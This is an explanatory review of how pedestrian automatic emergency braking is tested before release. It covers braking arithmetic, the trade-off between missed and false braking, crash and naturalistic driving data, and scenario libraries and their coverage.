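# Testing pedestrian-detecting driver assistance before large-scale release: methods, coverage and limits

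## How pedestrian emergency braking works and what a test must show

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB) is a driver assistance function that detects a pedestrian on a collision course and brakes if the driver does not. Volvo offered an early version on the S60 of model year 2011. In *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection*, Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson (2010) knew of no other system on sale that could avoid hitting a pedestrian by itself. The Volvo system could do so at speeds up to 35 km/h; above that, it could only reduce the impact speed. Some form of automatic braking now comes on nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research and rating body.

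Before selling a pedestrian emergency braking system in large numbers, a manufacturer must find out whether it brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian and whether it avoids braking otherwise. Testing this is difficult mostly because the two cases are so similar.

### From camera to brake

Most systems pair a forward-facing camera with a radar. According to Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, the camera usually identifies objects, the radar measures their distance and closing speed, and software combines the two, a step called sensor fusion. *Benefit Estimation Model for Pedestrian Auto Brake Functionality*, by Lindman, Ödblom and colleagues, describes the early Volvo system in detail. A black-and-white camera behind the windscreen covered 48 degrees and served mainly to classify objects. A radar in the grille covered 15 degrees and measured range,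 closing speed and angle. Fusion lowered the risk of braking for something that was not there. But if the software brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, the car won't brake for a pedestrian that one of them misses.

Classification failed on people who did not look like a standing adult. The camera needed to see a head, shoulders and legs, so it was less likely to register someone sitting or half-hidden. Volvo Cars' owner's manual, *Collision warning system*, added that a pedestrian had to be at least 80 cm tall and that the system could not detect anyone carrying a large item. Pedestrian detection switched off in darkness and in tunnels, even with streetlights. Current cars brake for pedestrians at night, but not dependably. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published in November 2026 by the US road safety regulator,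 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

The software needs more than one image before it brakes, because it has to follow the pedestrian from frame to frame to estimate speed and direction. In their simulation of the Volvo system, Lindman and colleagues counted a detection only after five consecutive frames with the whole pedestrian in view. Requiring more frames filters out some false detections, but the car travels farther before it can brake.

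The system must then predict whether the car will hit a pedestrian. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) describes a simple method with explicit thresholds. The software computes how long the car needs to brake. For each pedestrian, it predicts a spread of possible future positions and takes the share that overlaps the car's own future positions as the probability of collision. If that probability exceeds 0.5, it calculates the time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if car and pedestrian keep their present speed and course. It then divides the braking time by the time to collision and makes an emergency stop only if the ratio exceeds 0.99, which leaves almost no margin. The prediction can be wrong because the pedestrian may stop, turn or start running after it is made.

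The system usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does nothing. Brake force takes time to build, and the tyres' grip limits how hard the car can brake, regardless of the software.

### A stopping example

Take a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s. The delay is a realistic one. Lindman and colleagues gave the Volvo's brakes a lag of 0.1 s and let deceleration grow by 20 m/s² per second, which costs about as much road as a flat wait of 0.3 s. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance to a standstill is

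v·t + v²/(2a) = 4.2 m + 10.7 m = 14.9 m.

A car that needs 14.9 m to stop from 50 km/h would cover that distance in 1.07 s without braking, so the brake command must come while the time to collision is still at least 1.07 s. (The stop itself takes 1.84 s because the car slows on the way.) A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.5 m in 1.07 s. If the impact would be at the centre of a car 1.8 m wide, only the last 0.9 m of that walk is in front of the car, so the system must brake while the pedestrian is still about 0.6 m outside the car's path.

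Could that person still stop? López Rosado, Chien and colleagues (2016), in *Certainty and Critical Speed for Decision Making*, cite measurements in which pedestrians slowed at about 1.5 m/s² on average and 2.5 m/s² at most. From 5 km/h that means stopping within 0.64 m, or 0.39 m at the hardest. The same arithmetic for other speeds, treating the pedestrian as a point, gives this:

| Car speed and road | Distance to stop | Time to collision at last brake command | Pedestrian's distance from the car's path at that moment |
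|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km/h, dry (9 m/s²) | 8.2 m | 0.84 s | 0.27 m |
| 50 km/h, dry (9 m/s²) | 14.9 m | 1.07 s | 0.59 m |
| 60 km/h, dry (9 m/s²) | 20.4 m | 1.23 s | 0.80 m |
| 50 km/h, wet (7 m/s²) | 17.9 m | 1.29 s | 0.89 m |

At 35 km/h the system can delay braking until a pedestrian at full walking pace is too close to stop short of the car's path. At 60 km/h it has to brake while an average pedestrian could still stop with 16 cm to spare, and 50 km/h is close to the speed that separates these two cases. On snow, where Lindman and colleagues capped braking at 3 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to start braking while the pedestrian was still 2.7 m from its path.

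Real braking does not follow the formula exactly. López Rosado and colleagues ran nearly 1,000 track tests with two cars and soft dummies, and analysed 426 in which a dummy crossed in front of the car they call A. Deceleration peaked at about 10 m/s² but averaged only 6 m/s² over the whole stop, because the brakes took 0.72 s to reach full force. Even so, their fitted curve gives a stopping distance of 13.8 m from 50 km/h, counted from the start of braking, so the example is about right. They also fitted a curve for how far from the crash point the car began to brake, which at 50 km/h is also 13.8 m. Car A therefore had no margin left at about 50 km/h, and at higher speeds it typically began braking too late to stop before the crash point.

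All this assumes that the pedestrian comes into the sensors' view early enough. Haus (2021) found that most pedestrians were visible for at least one second before the crash, a threshold just short of the 1.07 s needed at 50 km/h, and that even an idealised system could not avoid every collision. Braking in time is harder when the view is obstructed. Where crash records noted an obstruction, Lindman and colleagues assumed that the pedestrian came into view 1.6 m to the side of the car's centre. In the 50 km/h example, the brake command is due when the pedestrian is 1.49 m from the centre, which leaves 0.08 s to collect five frames. At 60 km/h, the command is due before the pedestrian comes into view.

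### Missed braking and false braking

Missed braking means that the system fails to brake, or brakes too late, when a collision is coming. False braking means that it brakes when no collision is coming. If engineers make the car in the example wait 0.1 s longer to be surer of what the pedestrian will do, the pedestrian walks only another 14 cm, which adds little evidence, and the car hits at 18 km/h instead of stopping. If they instead make it brake 0.3 s earlier, the pedestrian is still a metre from the car's path and may only be walking up to the kerb. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), a study of collision warnings over a mobile network, found more false alarms for pedestrians than for cars because a person on foot can stop almost instantly.

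Manufacturers have tended to favour late braking. Volvo Cars' *Collision warning system* describes the function as "designed to be activated as late as possible" to avoid unnecessary intervention. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that a sudden full stop frightens the driver and risks a collision from behind, so engineers tune for extremely few false activations and accept more missed ones. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia analysed over 8,000 braking responses from IIHS pedestrian tests and found some stops abrupt enough to move occupants about in their seats. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet describes an NHTSA investigation, covering some 400,000 Teslas, into drivers' complaints of "phantom braking", though those complaints were not specifically about pedestrians.

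*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports a simulation of an emergency brake designed as a last-resort backup for an automated vehicle. The brake acted in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions with something crossing the car's path (76%) and braked wrongly in 799 of 71,497 harmless crossings (1.1%). Requiring several urgent scans in a row before braking kept the false-braking rate low, but a narrow object such as a pedestrian reaches that level of urgency only when the gap is already small. Even 1.1% would be a lot on the road, because a driver who met ten harmless crossings a day would get an unnecessary emergency stop about every nine days.

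Design choices can ease the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false activations. Better sensing can reduce both errors at once, which is why Volvo combined camera and radar. Volvo's software also treated the driver's own braking as confirmation of the threat and could then brake earlier. *Vision Zero* proposes gentler, earlier braking, on the grounds that false activations then do less harm and engineers can tolerate more of them.

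How much a strict test increases false braking is disputed. When NHTSA proposed tests in which a car must not touch the vehicle ahead, manufacturers objected that cars would have to brake earlier, when the driver might still steer clear. Honda expected that its systems would have to act on much less reliable recognition. In its final rule of May 2024, NHTSA called the worry about false braking hypothetical. By November 2026 it was asking the public for data on the problem, which suggests that the rule had not settled the question.

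Tests often cover failures to brake much more thoroughly than unnecessary braking. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) evaluated a prototype in 33 scenarios with a threat and three without. Three scenarios without a threat may expose a gross fault, but they cannot establish how often the system brakes unnecessarily.

### What testers want to know, and who they are

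Authorities want to know whether a system meets a rule. In Europe, an authority approves the vehicle type before sale, while in the US the manufacturer declares compliance and the regulator may test afterwards. In both cases, the result is a pass or fail for the speeds, lighting and dummy that the rule specifies.

Rating programmes, such as Euro NCAP in Europe and IIHS in the US, compare cars. They need tests hard enough to separate good systems from mediocre ones, and a scoring scheme, whose weights are partly a matter of judgement. Motoring clubs, such as AAA in the US and ADAC in Germany, also compare cars and can choose conditions that interest their members. ADAC tested six current models in the dark with pedestrians in reflective clothing. ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reports that the braking systems had trouble with this clothing, even though it makes people easier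 for drivers to see.

A pass or a ranking does not show how many injuries a system will prevent. Car A stopped before the dummy in 84% of the analysed runs, but that figure depends on the speeds López Rosado and colleagues chose, in steps of 5 mph. More runs at 50 mph would have lowered it. Forecasting injuries requires knowing how often each situation leads to a crash and what a given impact speed does to a person. López Rosado and colleagues quote a formula, based on German crashes, that puts a 70-year-old's risk of death at about 18% in an impact at 50 km/h and 3% at 30 km/h. By that formula, a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision may still remove most of the risk of death. Lindman and colleagues combined crash records with a model of the Volvo system and predicted 24% fewer deaths among pedestrians struck by the front of a car if every car had the system.

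How often a system brakes wrongly depends on ordinary driving, so the rate is naturally expressed per kilometre or per hour rather than per test run. A track test can include a dummy that halts at the kerb, as some of the runs in Indianapolis did, but it cannot reproduce the many uneventful encounters in which false braking occurs. The manufacturer needs answers to all four questions before release and usually has the most data on each.

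### Three levels of scenario

Engineers need an agreed way to describe traffic situations so that they can plan tests and compare results. A scenario is a description of a course of events in traffic. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) distinguished three levels of detail for scenarios in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, because safety experts need plain language to discuss hazards, while a test rig needs exact numbers.

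A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as an adult walking from the near side across the path of a car going straight ahead. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. In the daytime version of this crossing in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the car's speed ranges from 10 to 60 km/h and the point of impact from 10% to 90% of the car's width, while the pedestrian moves at a steady 5 km/h. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, such as the 50 km/h car, 5 km/h pedestrian and central impact of the stopping example. Adding pass and fail criteria turns it into a test case, a distinction that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from an international standard. The three levels are still in use, though *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated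 Driving* (2025) further separates concrete scenarios that fix only attributes from those that fix whole trajectories.

Only concrete scenarios can be run on a track or in a simulator, and any continuous range contains infinitely many of them. Euro NCAP tests its daytime crossing at thirty combinations of six car speeds and five points of impact. A car at 47 km/h meeting a pedestrian at 6 km/h falls between the tested combinations. Menzel and colleagues let a logical scenario include a probability distribution for each parameter, showing how often each value occurs in reality, and correlations between parameters. A tester can check whether a car meets a rule without those distributions, but must have measured distributions to forecast injuries from test results.

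## Finding the traffic situations to test, from crash records and everyday driving

Testers mostly use crash records and recordings of ordinary driving to learn how often a traffic situation occurs, at what speeds and in what light. Crash records cover the situations that hurt people but contain little detail about the seconds before impact. Driving recordings capture that kind of detail, but almost none of them include a car hitting a pedestrian. Choosing a short list of scenarios from these data also takes a lot of judgement, which can affect the list as much as the data do.

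### What police reports contain

Two US national crash files matter most here. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of everyone who dies within 30 days of a traffic crash. The General Estimates System (GES), since replaced, was a sample of about 55,000 police-reported crashes a year, weighted to represent the whole country. In *Target Crashes and Safety Benefits Estimation Methodology for Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems*, Yanagisawa, Swanson and Najm (2014) used both files to choose pedestrian test scenarios for NHTSA. From 2005 to 2009, cars and other light vehicles hit about 311,000 pedestrians and killed 17,697.

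Files of this size give good counts by place, hour and weather. They are much less reliable on how drivers and pedestrians moved, because police officers arrive after the crash and rely on what people remember or admit. More than half of the GES cases had no travel speed, so Yanagisawa and colleagues assumed that drivers were going at about the speed limit unless the report listed speeding as a cause. For 39% of the pedestrians, GES listed "no action", which meant only that the report did not mention any. FARS had a code for the pedestrian's behaviour in about two-thirds of deaths.

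Crash records also leave out crashes that somebody avoided. A situation that drivers nearly always handle well will look rare in the records, even if an automatic system would handle it badly. As more cars brake automatically for pedestrians, the crashes these systems prevent will also disappear from the records, and those that remain will be harder to prevent on average.

### Reconstructing the last five seconds

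In-depth crash studies fill some of these gaps by sending investigators to a smaller number of crashes. The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) covers injury crashes around Hannover and Dresden and records more than 2,500 parameters for each, including details of the vehicles, the injuries and the path each party took (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*). *Real accident scenarios*, by VUFO, the Dresden institute that prepares much of the data, lists the evidence used to reconstruct a crash: skid marks, where everyone ended up, debris and blood, interviews, and data stored by the car. Investigators use this evidence to simulate the collision on a computer.

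In 2011 VUFO began converting the reconstructions into a standard set of tables called the pre-crash matrix, which describes the road, the surroundings and the movement of the people involved for up to five seconds before the first collision. *The GIDAS pre-crash-matrix 2016* reported that the collection held more than 8,000 crashes, with at most two participants in each, and was growing by over 1,000 a year. According to VUFO's *GIDAS Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM)*, the format has been open to any crash or scenario database since 2019. Developers can load the cases into a simulator to test a braking system.

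Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, analysed 471 of these reconstructions in which the car was going straight and a pedestrian crossed its path. Two seconds before impact, the cars averaged 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left. At impact they still averaged 33 and 39 km/h, which means many drivers had hardly braked. The pedestrians averaged about 7 km/h, compared with the steady 5 km/h of Euro NCAP's daytime adult crossing. Their speeds had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 km/h, and some were evidently running. All these speeds are estimates, and those for pedestrians are probably less reliable because a person on foot leaves no skid marks.

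GIDAS also samples crashes from two areas, and its cases do not match the national mix, so analysts weight them against police statistics. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, used 925 reconstructed junction crashes to represent about 9,600 a year across Germany. Petersson and colleagues found that straight crossings made up 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes in the raw GIDAS data and reversing cars 7%. After weighting, the shares were 52% and 17%, close to the 53% and 16% in Swedish insurance claims. Without weighting, a tester would give too much importance to straight crossings and too little to reversing.

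Weighting to German totals cannot remove differences between countries. Among straight-crossing crashes, 23% of the German GIDAS cases happened at a designated pedestrian crossing, compared with 61% of the Swedish insurance cases, and 72% of the GIDAS cases happened in daylight, compared with 48% of the Swedish cases. Part of these differences may come from how each source collects and codes its cases, but a list of test situations based on the German data would still differ from one based on the Swedish data. Cornec used GIDAS to pick crash scenarios meant to represent Europe and weighted it with a European database, but still listed representativeness as a limitation of the study.

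Estimates of how often pedestrians are hidden from view also depend on the data source. Something obstructed the view in 41% of the GIDAS crossing crashes, but US police reports noted an obstruction in only 19% of crashes in which the car was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing. NHTSA's own in-depth study of pedestrian crashes, from 1996 to 1998, found just 7%, so police reporting may not explain the gap. Streets, parking habits and definitions all differ, and these figures don't show how much each contributes.

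### Recording everyday driving

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of ordinary people driving instrumented cars on everyday trips. The method became popular with the 100-Car study, in which just over 100 people around Washington, DC drove their own or leased cars with recording equipment for 12 to 13 months. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) described it as the first instrumented-vehicle study designed mainly to record what happens before crashes.

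Its much larger successor, SHRP 2, ran from 2010 to 2013 at six US sites. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 3,500 people drove about 34 million miles (55 million km) in cars fitted with cameras, radar, GPS and motion sensors. There was too much video to watch in full, so software first searched the sensor data for harsh braking or acceleration, swerves and activations of safety systems. Trained reviewers then watched each flagged event and decided whether it was a crash, a near-crash or neither. They confirmed about 2,000 crashes, most of them too minor to be reported to the police, and about 7,000 near-crashes. They also coded about 32,000 randomly chosen moments of driving for comparison.

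This search finds events in which someone acted abruptly. A driver who passes very close to a pedestrian without noticing won't brake, so the event may not show up in the sensor data. This is a problem for testers because the system is supposed to help inattentive drivers.

Serious crashes are also too rare for the method. Ali and colleagues calculated that 1.13 passenger vehicles are involved in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles driven in the US. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 vehicles in all of SHRP 2 to be involved in a fatal crash of any kind, and fewer still in one with a pedestrian.

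The Transportation Active Safety Institute (TASI) in Indianapolis looked for pedestrian situations in everyday driving. *Pedestrian Behavior Analysis Using 110-Car Naturalistic Driving Data in USA*, by Du, Yang and colleagues, describes how TASI put off-the-shelf dashboard cameras in 110 cars for a year from March 2012. The cameras had a 120-degree field of view, recorded 30 frames per second, and stored GPS position and acceleration. By TASI's final count, the cars drove about 1.44 million miles (2.3 million km).

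The software searched for pedestrians rather than hard braking. With about half the footage processed, it had scanned 1.7 billion frames and flagged 2 million that might contain a pedestrian. Staff removed false detections and repeats, leaving 9,097 short videos. Analysts judged that 773 of these showed a potential conflict, about one per 700 miles of driving. Pedestrians crossing the road appeared in 24% of the videos but 55% of the potential conflicts. One in five crossings involved a potential conflict, compared with about one in 22 of the videos with a pedestrian walking in the direction of traffic.

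Most of these conflicts were mild. The time to collision averaged 3.84 s and ranged from 0.7 to 10.1 s, whereas the car in the stopping example does not have to brake until the time to collision falls to 1.07 s. Du and colleagues warn that the times in real crashes could be much shorter. The detection software also introduces bias. Staff checked only the frames it had flagged, so they never counted the pedestrians it missed, who may well be hard for a car's camera to detect too.

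Near misses are useful for choosing tests only if they resemble crashes. Yanagisawa and colleagues report a Japanese study that checked this. Between 2005 and 2009, recorders in 100 Tokyo taxis captured 163 near misses with pedestrians. The time to collision averaged 2.9 s when the view was clear and only 1.2 to 1.4 s when something hid the pedestrian. The researchers compared the near misses with 12,283 pedestrian deaths nationwide from 1999 to 2003. By day, pedestrians were crossing the road in 74% of the near misses and 67% of the deaths. At night the figures were 69% and 78%. The near misses broadly resembled the deaths, but a tester relying on them would have given too little weight to night crossings.

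Petersson and colleagues used two other kinds of recording. Roadside sensors at a crossing in Norway and another in Stockholm tracked more than 87,000 cars and 11,000 pedestrians. In Norway, many pedestrians cut the corner, stepping off at an angle well outside the painted lines. In Stockholm, pedestrians slowed as they approached the kerb and sped up just before stepping out, which a test dummy moving at constant speed does not reproduce. The other recordings were camera images that 33 Volvo cars with pedestrian assistance saved before hitting someone between 2022 and 2024. The system had failed to prevent every one of these crashes, so they have the opposite bias to ordinary crash files. They are useful for finding what still goes wrong, but are a poor guide to how often a situation occurs.

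### Joining the two kinds of data

Crash records lack motion data and driving recordings lack serious crashes, so it makes sense to combine them. Ali and colleagues did this with ten years of US police crash data and the SHRP 2 driving recordings, using turns at junctions as their example. They first had to define these turns separately for each source. In the crash data, they combined codes for location and vehicle movement. In the continuous recordings, software identified turns from the car's rotation, its GPS heading and the angle between the roads on a map, and found 2.1 million.

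Turning at a junction made up 2.3% of randomly sampled moments of driving, 12.7% of near-crashes and 19.4% of SHRP 2 crashes. In police-reported crashes, it accounted for 27.3% of the vehicles when nobody died and 13.3% when somebody did. Turning would therefore rank much higher in a list based on minor crashes than in one based on deaths.

To build a concrete test, the method separates road features, such as the number of lanes, from what the road users do. It then draws values for each from the combined data. If a police report doesn't give a speed, the method takes a plausible range from the recordings.

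Filling in missing crash speeds from ordinary traffic could make a test far too easy, because drivers who crash may not drive like everyone else. At the Norwegian crossing, where the limit is 50 km/h, Petersson and colleagues measured an average of 24 km/h two seconds before the crossing. The cars in the German reconstructions averaged 37 to 44 km/h two seconds before impact. The comparison is rough, because the roadside figure includes every passing car and the places are different. But with the braking figures from the stopping example, a car needs 4.5 m to stop from 24 km/h and about 12 m from 44 km/h.

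Petersson and colleagues also combined sources, but mainly to find out what the usual tests leave out. They examined 140 straight-crossing crashes individually, using reconstructions, site photographs, insurance files and the Volvo images. In 124 of them, posts, fences, bins or similar objects stood nearby, most often several posts. In 67, something at least partly hid the pedestrian, usually a moving, stopped or parked vehicle. Only 16 cases had the uncluttered surroundings of a standard track test. The cases were not a random sample, so these figures are not national shares. The researchers proposed adding such objects to existing tests, and their work contributed to the variations that Euro NCAP introduced in 2026.

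### From 113 combinations to four scenarios

To arrive at a short list of situations, Yanagisawa and colleagues began with the 311,000 pedestrians in GES and kept the 299,786 (96%) hit by a forward-moving vehicle, because the systems face forward. In FARS, the same filter kept only 11,792 of the 17,697 deaths, apparently in large part because many records lacked the necessary codes.

Next they paired each vehicle movement with each pedestrian action, which gave 113 combinations. They removed every combination with an "other", "unknown" or "no action" entry, leaving 67 combinations and 148,871 pedestrians. They had now excluded half of the pedestrians for lack of information.

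They ranked the remaining combinations by frequency and again by harm. One measure of harm was economic cost, and the other was the number of years of life and working capacity lost. Turning left into someone crossing improperly came fifth by frequency but ninth by cost, since cars turn slowly. Finally they merged similar combinations. Crossing improperly and darting into the road both became "crossing", and they made no distinction between junctions and other stretches of road because the system has to do much the same in both places. The result was four scenarios:

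- a car going straight and a pedestrian crossing,
- a car turning right and a pedestrian crossing,
- a car turning left and a pedestrian crossing,
- a car going straight and a pedestrian walking along the road.

Yanagisawa and colleagues report that the four scenarios account for 98% of the harm but only 46% of the cases. These percentages have different bases. The total for harm covers only the 67 known combinations, while the total for cases also includes people whose crashes the police did not describe clearly enough to classify. Among the known combinations, the four scenarios contain about 93% of the people hit, so their share of the harm is only slightly larger than their share of the cases.

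The researchers also used judgement as well as statistics to choose scenarios. They kept the two turning scenarios, which together caused about 2% of the harm, because they are common and involve complicated manoeuvres. According to Yanagisawa and colleagues, a German industry group identified six typical scenarios but dropped the two with turning cars. It assumed that these would look to a radar like a straight approach with an obstruction, which crash records could not have confirmed.

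### Weighting by frequency or by deaths

After choosing the scenarios, the tester has to decide how much weight to give each one. The table shows the US figures rescaled so that the four scenarios add up to 100% in each column, apart from rounding.

| Scenario | People hit (GES) | Economic cost (GES) | Deaths (GES) | Deaths (FARS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, pedestrian crossing | 83% | 87% | 88% | 71% |
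| Turning right, pedestrian crossing | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Turning left, pedestrian crossing | 6% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Straight, pedestrian along the road | 9% | 11% | 12% | 27% |

Walking along the road is a minor scenario by frequency, not much more common than the left turn, but it accounts for more than a quarter of the deaths in FARS, where the left turn accounts for very few. The death figures in FARS and GES differ, although they cover the same country and years. GES is a sample, and the two files code pedestrians' actions differently. The GES totals for left turns only add up if people standing, lying or working in the road count as "crossing". FARS has a code for walking and similar activities in the road, and some of the same people may be counted there as "along the road". The cost estimate is based on GES, so it uses the lower figure for walking along the road.

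The share of pedestrian deaths that involve walking along the road varies widely between European sources. The AsPeCSS project used British, German and French data to define seven accident scenarios for pedestrian braking tests. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* gives the weights the project derived from British and German deaths: 30% for pedestrians crossing from the far side of the road with a clear view, 23% for the same from the near side and 19% for walking along the road. In the data of Petersson and colleagues, movement along the road accounted for 8% of deaths in the Swedish insurance claims and 3% in weighted GIDAS, though a quarter of the GIDAS deaths were classed as "other or unknown". A test programme that took its weights from GIDAS might leave this scenario out, while one that used FARS would have to make it a priority.

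The AsPeCSS weights also change with injury severity. Those three scenarios together accounted for 60% of people killed or seriously injured and 72% of those killed, while the other scenarios' share fell from 24% to 11%.

Weighting by deaths also means more testing in the dark and at higher speeds. In the US data, 61% of the pedestrians hit while walking along the road were hit in the dark, whereas more than half of the cases in each of the other three scenarios happened in daylight. In Sweden, 42% of the straight-crossing crashes in the insurance claims happened at night, dusk or dawn, compared with 57% of those in the fatal-crash records. Most US cases happened at 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, but deaths clustered at about 35 to 45 mph. Yanagisawa and colleagues concluded that a system should work up to 50 mph (80 km/h) and be very accurate below 35 mph, with the caveat that their speeds came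 from incomplete police reports.

GES recorded alcohol for 13% of all pedestrians hit while crossing in front of a car going straight, and for 68% of those who died. Yanagisawa and colleagues suggest that an intoxicated person may wander into the road unexpectedly. This movement is hard to reproduce with a dummy on a straight track.

Researchers can recognise darkness as important and still leave it out of their tests. Wisch, Seiniger and colleagues (2013), in *European project AsPeCSS*, found that a high proportion of the pedestrians killed or seriously injured by cars were hit in the dark, and they divided all seven accident scenarios into daylight and dark versions. But they chose three "base" test scenarios to develop in detail and left darkness to possible later tests, in case systems turned out to be sensitive to it, as Volvo's early system already was.

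## Building a scenario library and measuring its coverage

A short list of situations, such as the four that Yanagisawa and colleagues chose, is only the start of a test plan. "A car going straight and a pedestrian crossing" doesn't specify how fast each moves, how dark it is or what blocks the view. Testers draw test cases with these details from a database called a scenario library. They also need to know how much of real traffic the library covers. Most methods for measuring this coverage come from research on automated vehicles, but they also apply to pedestrian AEB.

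### From one crossing to 15,625 tests

Suppose that a person steps out from behind a parked van and walks across the path of a car going straight ahead. To turn this functional scenario into a logical one, a tester might choose the following six parameters, with five values to represent the range of each:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Car speed | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian speed | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 km/h |
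| Point of impact across the car's width | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% |
| Distance from the car's centre line at which the pedestrian comes into view | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 m |
| Light | daylight, dusk, bright street lighting, dim street lighting, none |
| Pedestrian's height | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 m |

Taking one value from each row gives 5⁶ = 15,625 concrete scenarios. The nearly 1,000 track tests that López Rosado and colleagues ran would cover about 6% of them.

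Testing each value once can miss failures that occur only when certain values are combined. In the stopping example, the brake command for a car at 50 km/h had to come 1.07 s before impact. At that moment, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is 1.49 m from the point of impact, and one running at 9 km/h is 2.68 m away. If the impact would be at the car's centre and the van hides anyone more than 2 m from the centre line, the walker has been in view for 0.37 s, but the runner is still hidden. A car could therefore pass a test with a fast pedestrian in full view and another with a slow pedestrian coming out from behind the van, and still hit a fast pedestrian coming out from behind the van.

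### How StreetWise turns recordings into scenarios

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Dutch research organisation TNO fills its scenario library, StreetWise. TNO starts with lists of the objects that a recording car's software has recognised, which give each object's type, position, speed and heading over time. A pedestrian the software missed therefore never enters the library. The lists take up about a hundredth of the space of the raw sensor data and do not depend on the make of sensor. TNO uses satellite positioning and a map to add lanes, junctions and pavements, and weather records to add rain and light.

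Detection software then divides each object's movement into activities, such as braking, turning or changing lane, and searches for combinations that match the definition of a scenario category. For the crossing, a rule might require a car driving forward, a pedestrian moving sideways across its lane, and paths that would meet within a few seconds. Each match receives tags, which TNO arranges in trees. "Driving forward" branches into accelerating, keeping speed and decelerating, so a user can search broadly or narrowly. Finally, the software fits curves to the movements and stores the curves' parameters.

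With enough matches, TNO can estimate how often each parameter value occurs and which values tend to occur together. Testers can draw concrete scenarios from these distributions, but most will be easy if they are drawn in proportion to their frequency. Testers may therefore want to use importance sampling, which means picking hard cases more often and correcting for this when using the results to forecast what will happen on the road.

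The distributions can also help to set the limits of each range. In the StreetWise report, de Gelder and colleagues suggest choosing the range so that

E[n] · (1 − p) = ε,

where E[n] is the expected number of such scenarios per hour of driving, p is the share of them inside the range, and ε is how many per hour the tester is willing to leave out. If drivers met a crossing pedestrian once an hour and the tester accepted one crossing outside the range per 1,000 hours, the range would have to include 99.9% of crossings. The limits then depend on the rarest observations, for which the data are thinnest. De Gelder and colleagues therefore offer a second version that fits a separate distribution to the extreme values.

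StreetWise users can look up statistics through a website or a programming interface. They can also download parameter distributions and ready-made test scenarios in open formats that simulators can read. The library does not contain the raw recordings.

Pedestrians are one of the weaker areas of TNO's scenario library. A narrow forward-facing sensor may miss someone approaching from the side, so TNO recommends a wider view and says drones and roadside cameras are useful sources for junctions. TNO grades its scenario categories from level 1, where the category is only an idea, to level 5, where the definition is stable and the statistics are accurate. Automatic detection starts at level 3. In 2024, the categories at level 3 or above covered most of what happens on motorways, but TNO still needed more of them for urban areas, where pedestrians are most common.

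### Connecting libraries across Europe

De Gelder and colleagues think no single organisation can collect a reasonably complete set of scenarios for a system that has to work in several EU countries. The EU-funded SUNRISE project therefore developed a way to search several libraries at once. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes it as a federation layer, a common interface through which a tester can query databases that differ in format and stay with their own hosts. The paper lists Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center as examples of scenario databases. A second project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers the conditions of interest, and records that let someone reconstruct a search later.

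StreetWise supplies scenarios and statistics. SUNRISE offers a way to access libraries of that kind, and according to the EU's research portal CORDIS, its outputs also include an open-access library of test cases and a web handbook. It is unclear how far the databases have been connected in practice. A 2026 funding call on CORDIS still described integrating them as future work.

Pooling libraries can also distort the statistics, because each source samples a different mix of traffic, as the German and Swedish crash data did. The StreetWise report warns that simply merging sources gives inaccurate distributions. A tester can use an unusual crossing scenario from another country's library, but can't assume it is equally common at home.

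### Coverage and completeness

Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that the data or tests include. Completeness is the extent to which that set includes everything relevant that happens on the road. Running all 15,625 tests in the grid would give 100% coverage, but none of them would include rain or a person carrying a large box, because the grid has no row for either.

Researchers use the word "completeness" in several ways. The review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025) applies it mainly to individual scenarios, which are complete if they specify everything a test needs, such as speeds and lighting. The review also cites Glasmacher and colleagues, who call a whole set of scenario categories complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. They treat completeness as yes-or-no but do not define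 "adequately".

The defined set is often the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, light and weather in which a system is meant to work. The domain for pedestrian detection in Volvo's early system excluded darkness, so Volvo could have covered all of it without testing at night, even though its customers drove at night. De Gelder and colleagues call the conditions a vehicle actually meets the "target operational domain", and leave it to future research to measure how much of this the design domain covers.

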